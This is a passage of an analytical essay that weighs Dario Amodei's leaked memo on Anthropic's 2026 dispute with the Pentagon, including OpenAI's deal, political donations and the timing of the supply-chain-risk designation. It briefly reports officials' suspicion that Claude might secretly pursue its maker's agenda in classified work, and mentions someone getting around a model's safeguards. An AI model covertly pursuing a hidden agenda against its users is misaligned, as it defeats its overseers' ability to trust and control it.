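This history shows that Amodei's distrust was sincere and that a colleague with a very different career shared it, but it can't show that any particular statement in February was false. It is also a reason to be cautious about Amodei as a witness. According to the Journal, he had recently compared the court fight between Altman and Elon Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. Anthropic staff knew the company's brand strategy as the "healthy alternative." Altman had called Anthropic's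 Super Bowl advertising "clearly dishonest" and accused the company of "doublespeak." At a summit in New Delhi that February, the two men touched elbows when the other leaders on stage joined hands.

### Altman as peacemaker

Amodei's most serious personal charge was that Altman was trying to make it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic "by undercutting our public support."

Altman did present himself as a peacemaker. On Thursday he told staff that he hoped to "help de-escalate things," and on Friday he criticized the Pentagon's threats on television. He was also negotiating for the work Anthropic stood to lose. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that he told a staff meeting on Friday afternoon that an agreement was emerging. Her story first ran at 5:43 p.m., 29 minutes after Hegseth's post about Anthropic, so officials probably knew a replacement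 was close when they cut Anthropic off.

That would have made the decision easier. Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but Axios reported that officials did not see its model, Grok, as a full substitute for Claude. If OpenAI had held out too, the Pentagon would have had much less to fall back on. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called the designation "a massive overreaction and a dark precedent." When another user argued that OpenAI could probably have averted it by standing with Anthropic, roon answered, "this is possible, yes." thezvi agreed with that user. He believed Altman was trying to calm things down but had made them worse by giving up his leverage and going along with the Pentagon's messaging.

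There is a decent case that Altman's deal hurt Anthropic, but very little evidence that he intended it to, and OpenAI's conduct afterwards suggests he didn't. LaRossa, OpenAI's head of US national security policy, told a conference that "we are actually working to have the secure risk designation removed from Anthropic," and that the label "shouldn't be applied to a U.S. industry counterpart." The Decoder also reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes OpenAI, wrote to the Pentagon with concerns about the designation.

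LaRossa didn't explain what OpenAI was doing, and the company risked little by saying this once it had its contract. But OpenAI had a selfish reason to mean it, since a government that could treat Anthropic this way over a contract dispute could one day treat OpenAI the same way. Amodei wrote the memo on the first night, before any of this had happened. An ordinary commercial motive also explains Altman's behavior well enough, because he wanted the Pentagon's business and preferred that nobody get hurt.

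### Placating employees and preventing abuses

Amodei's explanation for the two companies' different choices was that OpenAI "cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses."

OpenAI's leaders had reason to worry about their employees. Some had signed a letter on Thursday urging them to resist the Pentagon's pressure, and Altman promised a staff meeting and office hours in a message that evening. After the deal, staff complaints helped bring about the 2 March amendment.

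But the amendment is also a problem for Amodei's contrast between placating employees and preventing abuses. OpenAI changed the contract partly to satisfy its employees, and the new language gave Americans somewhat more protection on paper than existing law did. The employees wanted to prevent abuses, so OpenAI had to address abuses to placate them. Amodei would presumably answer that they would have settled for terms that only looked protective. The original deal may have fit that description, but many employees did not accept it.

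Anthropic also had an audience to please. A person briefed on the matter told Reuters that Amodei could no longer give in "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers" who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. The security expert Schneier argues in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* that a moral reputation has market value and that standing up to the Pentagon was "quite possibly worth the cost of the lost contracts." Anthropic's principles and self-interest therefore favored the same choice, at least in the consumer market. Still, Amodei refused when he faced the loss of his Pentagon contract and a threat to much of his other business, and nobody could have known on that Thursday how the public would respond. His refusal is fairly good evidence that Anthropic cared about its red lines, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI cared about its own.

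### "Sort of a gullible bunch"

Near the end of the memo, Amodei said he thought OpenAI's "attempted spin/gaslighting" was failing with the public and the press, and that his main concern was "how to make sure it doesn't work on OpenAI employees." He called the employees "sort of a gullible bunch," which he attributed to "selection effects," but thought it important to contest what Altman was telling them.

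Amodei presumably meant by "selection effects" that people who distrusted Altman had already left, so those who remained were on average more willing to believe him. Amodei and nearly a dozen colleagues left around the end of 2020. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly advanced AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

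That reasoning is plausible as a claim about averages, but the staff's behavior in the following days doesn't fit it well. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal and said the two issues "deserved more deliberation than they got." When Anthropic sued over the designation, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a supporting brief within hours, signing in a personal capacity.

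These totals combine two companies, and people who sign letters are probably less trusting than most of their colleagues. Many OpenAI employees may have believed Altman, but Amodei most needed to reach those with doubts, and many of them had already taken a public risk to support Anthropic's position.

Amodei addressed the memo to his own staff, so it could influence OpenAI's staff only indirectly, perhaps through conversations with friends and former colleagues. The technical argument was useful for this because OpenAI's engineers could check for themselves whether a model can distinguish purchased data from data that customers gave with consent. After the leak, they read that argument in the same memo in which Amodei called them gullible. Anyone at OpenAI could now quote that insult to dismiss the memo as a rival's contempt, and colleagues who agreed with the memo had to defend a man who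 had insulted their team.

Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei also dismissed OpenAI's supporters as "Twitter morons." The insults probably did limited damage among OpenAI's employees, since some of them signed the court brief days after the leak. But the brief was about the government's treatment of Anthropic, so employees could sign it without accepting anything Amodei had said about Altman.

### Public opinion and the App Store

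Amodei told his staff that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes," and added, "#2 in the App Store now!" Most of the figures journalists later used to make the same point come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app usage.

Lee (2026) reports in Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday, 28 February, from the day before. The average daily change over the previous month had been 9%. One-star reviews rose 775% the same day. Claude's US downloads grew 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and on Monday they passed ChatGPT's for the first time.

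The percentages are large partly because they start from small numbers. Lee gives no count of uninstalls, and ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only 2% lower than a week earlier. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. A committed minority of users was angry with OpenAI, but most people kept using ChatGPT.

None of the Saturday figures existed when Amodei wrote the memo, but Claude's second-place rank on Apple's chart did, and it fits the date he gave. Amodei says in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that he wrote the memo within a few hours of the announcements by Trump, Hegseth and OpenAI, which puts it on Friday evening in San Francisco. CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Passes ChatGPT, Now #1, on Apple's 'Top Apps' Chart*, reported that Claude was in second place "by late Friday." It was still second on Saturday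 afternoon and reached first place later that day, by Sensor Tower's estimate. The rank would also fit a memo from Saturday morning, but not one from Sunday or Monday.

The rank was poor evidence for Amodei's claim, though. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Claude rises to No. 2 in the App Store*, Claude was already sixth on Wednesday and fourth on Thursday, before OpenAI had a deal. Fortune (2026) traces the climb to the Super Bowl advertisements, before which Claude ranked 42nd. Its second place on Friday evening mostly reflected advertising and news about Anthropic's refusal. ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% that day. Amodei turned out to be right that many users would dislike the deal, but he had almost no way of knowing that yet.

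### What Altman and OpenAI said afterwards

After the leak, Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Nolan took this as a veiled response to Amodei's line about "dictator-style praise" for Trump. Altman didn't answer the memo point by point.

The remark is a weak description of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic had declined to sign a contract, offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers and said it would go to court, which are all normal things for a company to do in a democracy. Altman had a better point if he meant that elected officials, not chief executives, should decide how the military uses AI, but Amodei had said much the same about military decisions. The remark also didn't address the accusation that Altman had misled people about his own contract.

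Before the leak, he had already conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and TechRadar's *'Straight up lies'* reports that he also called the announcement "rushed." Those admissions fit a careless announcement better than a planned deception.

In a later memo that also leaked, OpenAI's chief revenue officer accused Anthropic of relying on fear and restriction, and of believing that "a small group of elites should control AI," according to Universe of AI's *OpenAI's internal memo just leaked. And they are scared of Anthropic*, which cites CNBC. The memo was mainly about competition for customers and did not reply to Amodei's charges.

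## What the memo said about the White House's motives

Amodei also told his staff why he thought the Pentagon and the Trump administration "do not like us." *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his five "real reasons" at length. He wrote that Anthropic had not donated to Trump, while OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, "have donated a lot," and that Anthropic had not given Trump "dictator-style praise," while Altman had. He also wrote that Anthropic had supported AI regulation, told the truth about issues such as job losses, and held its red lines "with integrity."

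Only the claims about donations and praise accuse the administration of personal favoritism. The rest describe policy disagreements, and any government may dislike a company that lobbies against its agenda. Much of the coverage highlighted the remark about praise. Tangermann put it in the headline of *Dario Amodei Says Trump Is Mad*, and Martin Peers wrote in The Information's newsletter that Amodei's best hope might be a full apology for at least that comment. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) summarized the memo as calling Trump a petty dictator. This goes further than the words Kahn quotes, in which Amodei called the praise dictator-style but did not call Trump a dictator.

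### The Brockman donation

Amodei was right that Brockman had given a lot. Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, according to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Schouten's *Trump’s super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace* reports from the committee's filings that the gift was nearly a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised between 1 July and 22 December.

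Some accounts misstate the donations. Fortune (2026) reports that the Brockmans gave $25 million each, but the Brennan Center figure it cites is for the couple. The Independent, citing an NBC News analysis of federal filings, reports that each gave $12.5 million on the same day. Kahn calls Brockman the committee's largest single donor, but Foris Dax, the parent company of Crypto.com, had given $30 million by early February 2026.

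These were personal gifts, and Amodei blurred the difference between the company and its president by writing "OpenAI/Greg." Altman also gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund in late 2024, according to Tangermann. An official who wanted to reward OpenAI's leaders might not care whether the money came from them or from the company.

Brockman was not a longtime Republican donor. NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* reports that his largest earlier federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016. The couple also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry. Brockman wrote on X that he wanted to support policies that advance American innovation, and praised the administration for its "growth-focused mindset." Even if he was sincere, the donation could have made officials friendlier to OpenAI.

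Anthropic also spent money on politics. In February 2026, it announced a $20 million contribution to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) later said the group could not use the money to influence elections, so the gift was not equivalent to Brockman's. But if officials did resent how Anthropic spent its money, its funding of supporters of regulation may have bothered them as much as the lack of a donation to Trump.

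### Altman's praise of Trump

In 2016 Altman accused Trump of promoting "casual racism, misogyny, and conspiracy theories," according to Fortune (2025). He changed his position in January 2025, the week Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project involving OpenAI. Altman wrote on X that watching Trump more carefully had changed his view and that "he will be incredible for the country in many ways," according to *Sam Altman has ‘changed his perspective’ on Trump* (Nolan, 2025). He added that he would not agree with Trump on everything.

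The best example is a White House dinner for technology executives on 4 September 2025, the same month as the Brockmans' donation. Trump invited guests to speak about their companies in front of the press. The American Presidency Project's transcript, *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025), records Altman thanking Trump for being "such a pro-business, pro-innovation president" and calling it "a very refreshing change." Altman said of the investment boom, "I don't think that would be happening now without your leadership." Brockman said he was impressed by the administration's optimism about AI.

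Altman's remarks were flattery, but "dictator-style" is a harsh description of them. Executives often thank presidents at dinners. At this one, Tim Cook of Apple, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also thanked Trump for his leadership or his policies, and Safra Catz of Oracle was at least as effusive as Altman. Amodei may have been thinking of the setting, in which some of the richest people in the country took turns thanking the president on camera.

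Kahn reports that Trump did not invite Amodei to the dinner or on a state visit to Britain that month. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop all its restrictions came later, in the fall, so relations were probably already cool before the contract dispute.

According to Anthropic, Amodei attended an energy event with Trump in Pennsylvania that summer, and the company endorsed the White House's AI Action Plan. But Amodei had also reportedly called Trump "a feudal warlord" in a since-deleted Facebook post urging friends to vote for Kamala Harris. If Trump's circle held a personal grudge, that post seems a likelier cause than a lack of praise from Amodei.

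### The quarrels over regulation and surveillance

The claim about regulation has better evidence, because a senior official publicly criticized Anthropic on this point months before the memo. Anthropic had opposed a proposed federal law that would have stopped states from regulating AI. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House "AI czar," accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means that a large company pushes for rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was hurting startups.

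Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called it "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a statement arguing that AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics." Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) lists the points of agreement he offered, including federal contracts, former Trump officials on the staff and a shared preference for a national AI standard. The memo describes a company that simply refused to go along with the administration, and omits how hard he tried to repair the relationship.

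The disagreement was still real. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order meant to block states from enforcing their own AI rules. Like the administration, OpenAI executives had argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation.

Sacks's hostility was also ideological. Kahn reports that Sacks was warning in 2023, before he held office, that leading AI labs would seek regulations only they could comply with. He later called Anthropic's leaders "committed leftists." The company had hired several officials from the Biden administration, including Ben Buchanan, who helped design export controls on AI technology that Trump dismantled. It had also stopped using two law firms after they reached settlements with Trump. Amodei left all this off his list, though it probably did as much as the lack of donations to make Anthropic look like a political opponent.

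The claim about job losses is the hardest to test. At the September dinner, Trump predicted that new data centers would produce "job numbers like our country has never seen before," and Sacks described a boom for electricians and carpenters. Amodei contradicted that message when he warned about job displacement, which would give officials a reason to dislike his warnings. But Hegseth didn't mention jobs when he announced the designation, and Sacks linked his accusation of fear-mongering to regulation.

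The red lines had irritated the White House well before the Pentagon's ultimatum. Albergotti (September 2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies, because its policy did not allow surveillance of US citizens. Two senior officials said this had deepened hostility to the company. One thought the policy amounted to a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies work. The officials also suspected that Anthropic enforced its rules selectively, based on politics, and kept them vague so that it could interpret them broadly. OpenAI's policy prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals," which left room for legal monitoring.

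This supports Amodei's claim that the red lines had made Anthropic unpopular. It also means that officials had a complaint about the product itself. An agency that pays for a model and then finds it can't use the model for some of its lawful work has reason to be annoyed, regardless of the supplier's political donations.

### The administration's own explanation

The administration's stated reasons also start from the refusal that Amodei was proud of. In a post on 27 February, Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic’s models for every LAWFUL purpose." He presented this as a question of who commands the military, and said "unelected tech executives" would not decide its future. *Department of War*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the full post.

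Hegseth was also concerned about reliability in wartime, and wrote that Big Tech's "ideological whims" would never hold American troops hostage. Military planners have to know that a tool will work during an operation, and they can be less sure of this when the supplier reserves the right to object. Anthropic's best answer was its promise to avoid disrupting military operations while the Pentagon moved to another supplier.

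Officials also suggested that Claude itself might be untrustworthy. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which sets out the values and principles the model should follow. Nolan reported that Michael had described the constitution, before the 27 February deadline, as a corporate plot to "impose on Americans their corporate laws." On 4 March, the day the memo leaked, an administration official told Axios that "you can't trust Claude isn't secretly carrying out Dario's agenda in a classified setting." Two days later, Michael said on the *All-In* podcast that Boeing was welcome to use Claude for commercial jets but not for fighters, because he didn't trust what a model with Anthropic's "policy preferences" might produce.

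That worry is much closer to the statute's idea of supply chain risk than a disagreement about contract terms is. It would be more convincing with an example of Claude distorting military work, and Michael's comparison of jets does not include one. US forces were also still using Claude in the war with Iran, which makes it harder to believe that officials feared sabotage. However, the military might have kept a tool it distrusted because it had no replacement ready.

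The officials' insults sound more political than their arguments. Trump had called Anthropic's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs," and Michael had called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex." Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about dangers from AI. He mocked the company's terms of service as "defective altruism" and promised the troops a "more patriotic service."

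None of these remarks mentions donations or praise. That is weak evidence against Amodei's two claims about favoritism, since an official who acted for those reasons would be unlikely to say so. But the remarks suggest that officials saw the dispute as partly about loyalty and political sympathy, which is broader than either claim.

### Separating the motives

Kahn thinks Amodei's diagnosis is "likely correct," and it fits what happened, but so do other explanations. By the end of February 2026, OpenAI's executives had given money to Trump's causes, Altman had praised him, the company shared his objection to a patchwork of state AI laws, and it had accepted "all lawful purposes." Anthropic differed on all these points. Any of them could explain why the Pentagon preferred OpenAI, so comparing the two companies cannot show that the money or the praise was the reason.

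According to Kahn, people who later became Trump's advisers had once criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic for warning about AI's dangers and asking for regulation. By late 2025, Sacks was attacking Anthropic. OpenAI may have avoided similar attacks because of its donations, because it now wanted lighter regulation, or because officials found it easier to work with.

Several motives could also have contributed. Sacks cared about regulation, Michael about the contract, and Trump perhaps about loyalty. Amodei wrote about why the Pentagon and the administration "do not like us" as if they all had the same reasons.

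Companies that broke the pattern would be more informative. One example would be a large Trump donor that refused to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Hegseth had designated that company too, it would suggest that donations mattered little, whereas tolerating its refusal would be strong evidence of favoritism. A company that accepted the Pentagon's terms without having donated or offered praise would also help test whether favoritism played a role.

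The best evidence for favoritism is probably OpenAI's amended contract, which comes closest to showing how the Pentagon treated a donor that wanted restrictions. On 2 March the Pentagon accepted limits on domestic surveillance from OpenAI, whose president had given $25 million. Three days earlier, it had punished Anthropic for insisting on similar limits. But OpenAI had already agreed to "all lawful purposes," and its wording left more room for analyzing purchased data, so officials could have seen a real difference between the two contracts.

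Anthropic's earlier dealings with the Pentagon are evidence against the memo's explanation. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, even though Anthropic had given Trump nothing and Amodei had backed his opponent. Relations broke down after Michael took over the department's AI work and the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" of Anthropic's models. The Brockmans' donation also came between the agreement and the break, so the timing does not rule it out as a cause, but the new demand is the simpler explanation of why the talks failed.

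It doesn't explain why Hegseth went further than ending the contract and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Personal or political dislike seems more likely to have mattered in that decision than in the original disagreement, and a federal judge later found that the government had retaliated against the company. But that dislike could have come from the quarrel over regulation, Amodei's public refusal or his support for Harris, without officials thinking about donations at all.

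Mark Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Meta, which he runs, put a Trump ally on its board and contributed to the new White House ballroom. Kahn notes that Zuckerberg still failed to get the government to drop its antitrust suit against Meta. Donations do not guarantee favorable treatment, though Meta's failure is weak evidence of whether OpenAI benefited.

In June 2026 the administration again treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after someone found a way around Fable's safeguards. OpenAI held back the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, whereas Amodei had reportedly turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The difference in treatment may therefore reflect how the companies responded rather than favoritism. By then the memo and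 Anthropic's lawsuit had also given officials new reasons for resentment, so the episode is poor evidence of what they thought in February.

Private messages from before 27 February would be much better evidence of the officials' motives. An email in which an official complained that Anthropic had given nothing to Trump would directly support Amodei's claim. The Pentagon's case would be stronger if the messages showed officials seriously discussing milder measures and rejecting them for operational reasons. The passages that reporters quote from the memo contain no such evidence, and Amodei seems to have inferred the officials' motives from their behavior.

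All five of Amodei's reasons reflect well on Anthropic. A person briefed on investors' frustrations gave Reuters a less flattering explanation, which The Decoder quotes: "It's an ego and diplomacy problem." Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a conservative lobbying group that supports AI regulation, told Kahn that Anthropic had probably underestimated the importance of relationships and money in Washington. But he thought the main problem was the one Amodei had described, that other technology companies would do whatever the administration wanted and Anthropic would not.

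## The leak and its effect on the negotiations

Amodei sent his memo to more than 2,000 employees, by The Decoder's count, on a Friday night, and it leaked the following Wednesday. In the meantime he was trying to reconcile with the officials he had criticized in it. The Pentagon was negotiating new contract language with him while preparing paperwork to designate his company a supply-chain risk.

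### 28 February to 3 March

Federal agencies were already dropping Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, moved that same Friday to suspend Anthropic's models on its AI platform. On Monday, 2 March, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending its use of Anthropic's products, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work involving Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday.

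The talks with the Pentagon continued anyway. Amodei later described several days of "productive conversations" about how Anthropic could serve the military within its red lines, and how to ensure a smooth transition if it couldn't. Because the talks also covered an exit, the fact that they continued doesn't show that the two sides were heading for a deal.

Anthropic's investors wanted a settlement. Amodei spoke with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq discussed possible solutions with Anthropic's executives, according to The Decoder's summary of Reuters reporting. Some investors also contacted the Trump administration to try to ease tensions. Amazon had particular reason to worry. Its cloud division owns at least a tenth of Anthropic, according to the ownership disclosure in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), and also sells to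 the military. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic would have forced it to choose between the two.

The Pentagon contract was a small part of what investors stood to lose. Anthropic's sales were running at about $19 billion a year, with about 80% coming from business customers, who might drop Claude to stay on good terms with the government. More than a hundred of them contacted Anthropic to ask about the government's actions, and the company later estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

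It is unclear whether the investors achieved anything. Semafor reported that their failure to back Anthropic had hampered the talks. This is plausible, since at least one person briefed on their frustrations blamed Amodei's ego when speaking to a reporter, and any officials who heard the same complaint in private would have had less reason to make concessions.

On Tuesday evening, 3 March, Amodei told a Morgan Stanley technology conference that Anthropic and the Pentagon "have much more in common than we have differences," and promised that "we're going to try our very best" to resolve the dispute. The memo was still private, so the leak can't have caused his softer tone. He adopted it perhaps because of his investors, or because the talks were going better. He used nearly the same line about common ground in his public statement two days later.

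Hegseth signed the formal determination against Anthropic that same Tuesday. Amodei almost certainly didn't know, because the company first received notice on Wednesday.

### 4 and 5 March

On Wednesday morning Michael emailed Amodei that he had gone over Anthropic's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers. He thanked Amodei for being fast and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He attached new contract language and added that he was "running out of time."

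The Information reportedly published its story on the memo 17 minutes later. The court says the email was sent in the morning, while thezvi says the memo leaked in the afternoon. Both can be right if Michael wrote just before noon, or if the court was using California time.

Later that day, according to Anthropic, Hegseth notified it in writing that it was a supply-chain risk, effective immediately. He sent two letters, one for each statute he relied on. Anthropic doesn't give the hour, but the letters probably came after the story, because the story followed the email so quickly.

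The public learned of the letters only on Thursday. At 10:59 a.m. Washington time, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) still described a settlement as possible. According to thezvi's timeline, the journalist Katrina Manson reported the formal designation at about 1 p.m. The same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei published his apology that evening.

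### The source of the leak

Nobody has publicly identified the person who gave the memo to The Information. More than 2,000 people received it almost five days before the story ran, so an employee could have sent it to a reporter directly or shown it to a friend at another company who passed it on. thezvi called the leak uncharacteristic of Anthropic, which may help explain why Amodei felt able to write so freely to so many people.

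Amodei said that "Anthropic did not leak this post nor direct anyone else to do so." This denial covers the company's own conduct but leaves open the possibility that an employee acted alone. Amodei could hardly have vouched for every employee a day after the story appeared.

His stated reason, that it was "not in our interest to escalate this situation," is convincing. Anthropic was exchanging drafts with the Pentagon that morning, and its chief executive had just sounded conciliatory in front of investors, so its negotiators had strong reason not to want the memo published.

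An individual employee may have had different interests. Some staff presumably read the memo with pride and thought the public should see it. An employee who feared that Amodei was about to compromise could have wanted to make a compromise harder. There is no evidence for either motive, and a rival or an official who obtained a copy would also have had motives to leak it.

The 17-minute gap is probably a coincidence. The Information needed time to check the memo and write its story, so the leaker must have acted before Michael sent his email. Someone who knew the talks were progressing could still have leaked the memo on Monday or Tuesday to stop them.

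### When Hegseth decided

Many people read the memo on Wednesday and heard about the designation on Thursday, so they came to think the memo had caused it.

The official documents show a different order of events. After Hegseth's post of 27 February, his department still had to complete the written steps required by law. Michael supplied a four-page risk analysis dated 2 March. On 3 March the undersecretary for acquisition and the chief information officer jointly recommended the designation, and Hegseth made his formal determination. The letters that reached Anthropic on 4 March were dated 3 March.

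Hegseth also notified several committees of Congress when he made the designation. If he sent those notices on Tuesday too, he had committed himself to it outside his own department a day before the leak.

Press reports that give a later date mostly describe what outsiders could see. The Information wrote that the Pentagon designated Anthropic on Wednesday, which is when the letters arrived. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* noted that days after the 27 February deadline, the Pentagon still had not sent a formal designation. That is also correct, but Hegseth could have signed the designation on Tuesday and sent it on Wednesday.

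Anthropic and the government both date Hegseth's decision to before the leak, so on either account the leak could not have caused it. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reports that the government's lawyer told a hearing on 30 July that the government regarded only the letter of 3 March as Hegseth's official action. Anthropic argues that Hegseth had already decided on 27 February and that his officials wrote their recommendation afterwards to fit that decision.

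The determination doesn't mention the memo, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that the government knew of it when Hegseth signed, though an official could in theory have seen a private copy before Wednesday. The government later defended the decision by citing the memo as a sign of Anthropic's hostility, but that didn't make the memo a reason for the decision.

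The copy of Michael's risk analysis that Anthropic received on 19 March was undated, and the government later gave its date as 2 March. It is not known what time Hegseth signed the letters on Tuesday or what time they reached Anthropic on Wednesday. The delivery time matters more. Hegseth's staff may have held the signed letters overnight while Michael made a last attempt at a deal, then sent them when the memo appeared. They may equally have sent them on a schedule unrelated to the memo.

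### How close the two sides were

Michael's email is the best evidence that a deal was near. He was the Pentagon's chief negotiator, the Pentagon's lawyers had reviewed the draft, and he named only one change he still required. He raised no objection about weapons, which fits the earlier report that the two sides had probably found acceptable language on them. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said in a sworn declaration that the company had offered a sentence disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful military decisions, the power Hegseth had accused it of trying to seize.

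The remaining disagreement was about bulk collection, which means gathering data on large numbers of people at once. Michael had agreed to remove the word "unlawful" from that section. This looks like a real concession, because a ban on unlawful collection would only have repeated existing law. But he also required replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with."

He didn't quote the rest of the clause, but it presumably referred to the relevant laws. If so, the change in wording could reverse the outcome in the case that worried Amodei most. Suppose the Pentagon wants to buy a year of location records for every phone in Phoenix. Under "only as permitted under," Anthropic could ask which law allows the purchase, but under "in accordance with," the Pentagon could answer that no law forbids it.

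On this reading, Michael's new phrase would have taken back much of what he gave up by deleting "unlawful." It also resembles "consistent with applicable laws," the wording OpenAI had accepted two days earlier.

Michael said this was the one change he had to have, which would be odd if the two phrases meant the same thing, even though lawyers sometimes insist on familiar wording out of caution. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the phrases are equivalent because the law permits whatever it does not forbid.

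The email also leaves it unclear whether the clause covered the analysis of data the government had already bought, as opposed to its collection. The talks had already failed once, the week before, over a phrase about such analysis, so the two sides could still have been far from a deal even if they disagreed on only one phrase.

Michael may also have been applying pressure. Negotiators often say a deal is close to get the other side to accept the last demand, and he told Amodei that the Pentagon had gone "above and beyond" and made "significant concessions." He had written the risk analysis himself and presumably knew the designation was ready or nearly ready. His remark about running out of time may have referred to the letters, which would mean he thought an agreement could still stop them. He could also have meant a more ordinary deadline, or been bluffing.

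Michael had written in the risk analysis that Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an "unacceptable national security threat." That is hard to reconcile with his email. Most likely, he wrote the analysis to support a decision Hegseth had already announced, and the email because the Pentagon still wanted Claude.

The lead negotiator made no promise in the email about the designation. There is no sign that Hegseth had approved the new language, and no record of Amodei accepting it. The email shows that the negotiator thought, or wanted Amodei to think, that they could agree on a contract, but not that a contract would have ended the dispute.

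### What the leak changed

Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic and some of Amodei's advisers came to believe they had been "within inches of a deal." If they were right, the leak may have ended a near-agreement. The timing fits, and the overnight exchange of drafts suggests that both sides were working seriously. But these people had reasons to remember the talks this way, since a near-agreement makes the designation look gratuitous. The same article gives Hegseth's bottom line as "all lawful uses," which Anthropic had refused for months.

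The opposite view is that the leak made no difference because Hegseth had already decided. The dates support this for the designation itself, and he had publicly announced it as final, which made it embarrassing to reverse. But if the decision was already settled, it is hard to explain why Michael and the Pentagon's lawyers were still revising a contract the morning after Hegseth signed.

In the view of Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, government officials were negotiating privately and with some optimism while preparing a public punishment. She thought it plausible that they would have "quietly made a deal" after delivering the punishment. If so, a signed designation and a nearly finished contract could exist at the same time. That leaves open whether the leak destroyed the chance of using the contract to undo the designation.

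That chance probably existed. The letters gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal, and Hegseth could withdraw what he had signed. Months later, the government's lawyers argued that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, in which case no contract could have solved the problem. But Michael's conduct on 4 March suggests that he did not think that way at the time.

There is also decent evidence that the leak hurt the negotiations. thezvi, who had private sources, wrote that it disrupted them and that people spent Thursday morning trying to contain the fallout. Axios reported that the memo had "put negotiations in jeopardy." Martin Peers, in The Information's newsletter, contrasted it with the signs of compromise from the night before. By Wednesday evening, any official who argued for a settlement would have had to defend making peace with a man who had accused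 the Pentagon of lying and mocked the flattery that Trump received.

None of this shows that the leak was decisive. The senior Pentagon official who confirmed the designation to Axios attributed it to Anthropic's restrictions on lawful use and did not mention the memo. The two sides had also not settled the clause on bulk collection, and that disagreement alone might have ended the talks.

Most likely, Hegseth had decided before the leak, and the leak then spoiled a real but uncertain chance of getting him to change his mind. How good that chance was depends mostly on what Hegseth wanted, and Michael's email reveals very little about that.

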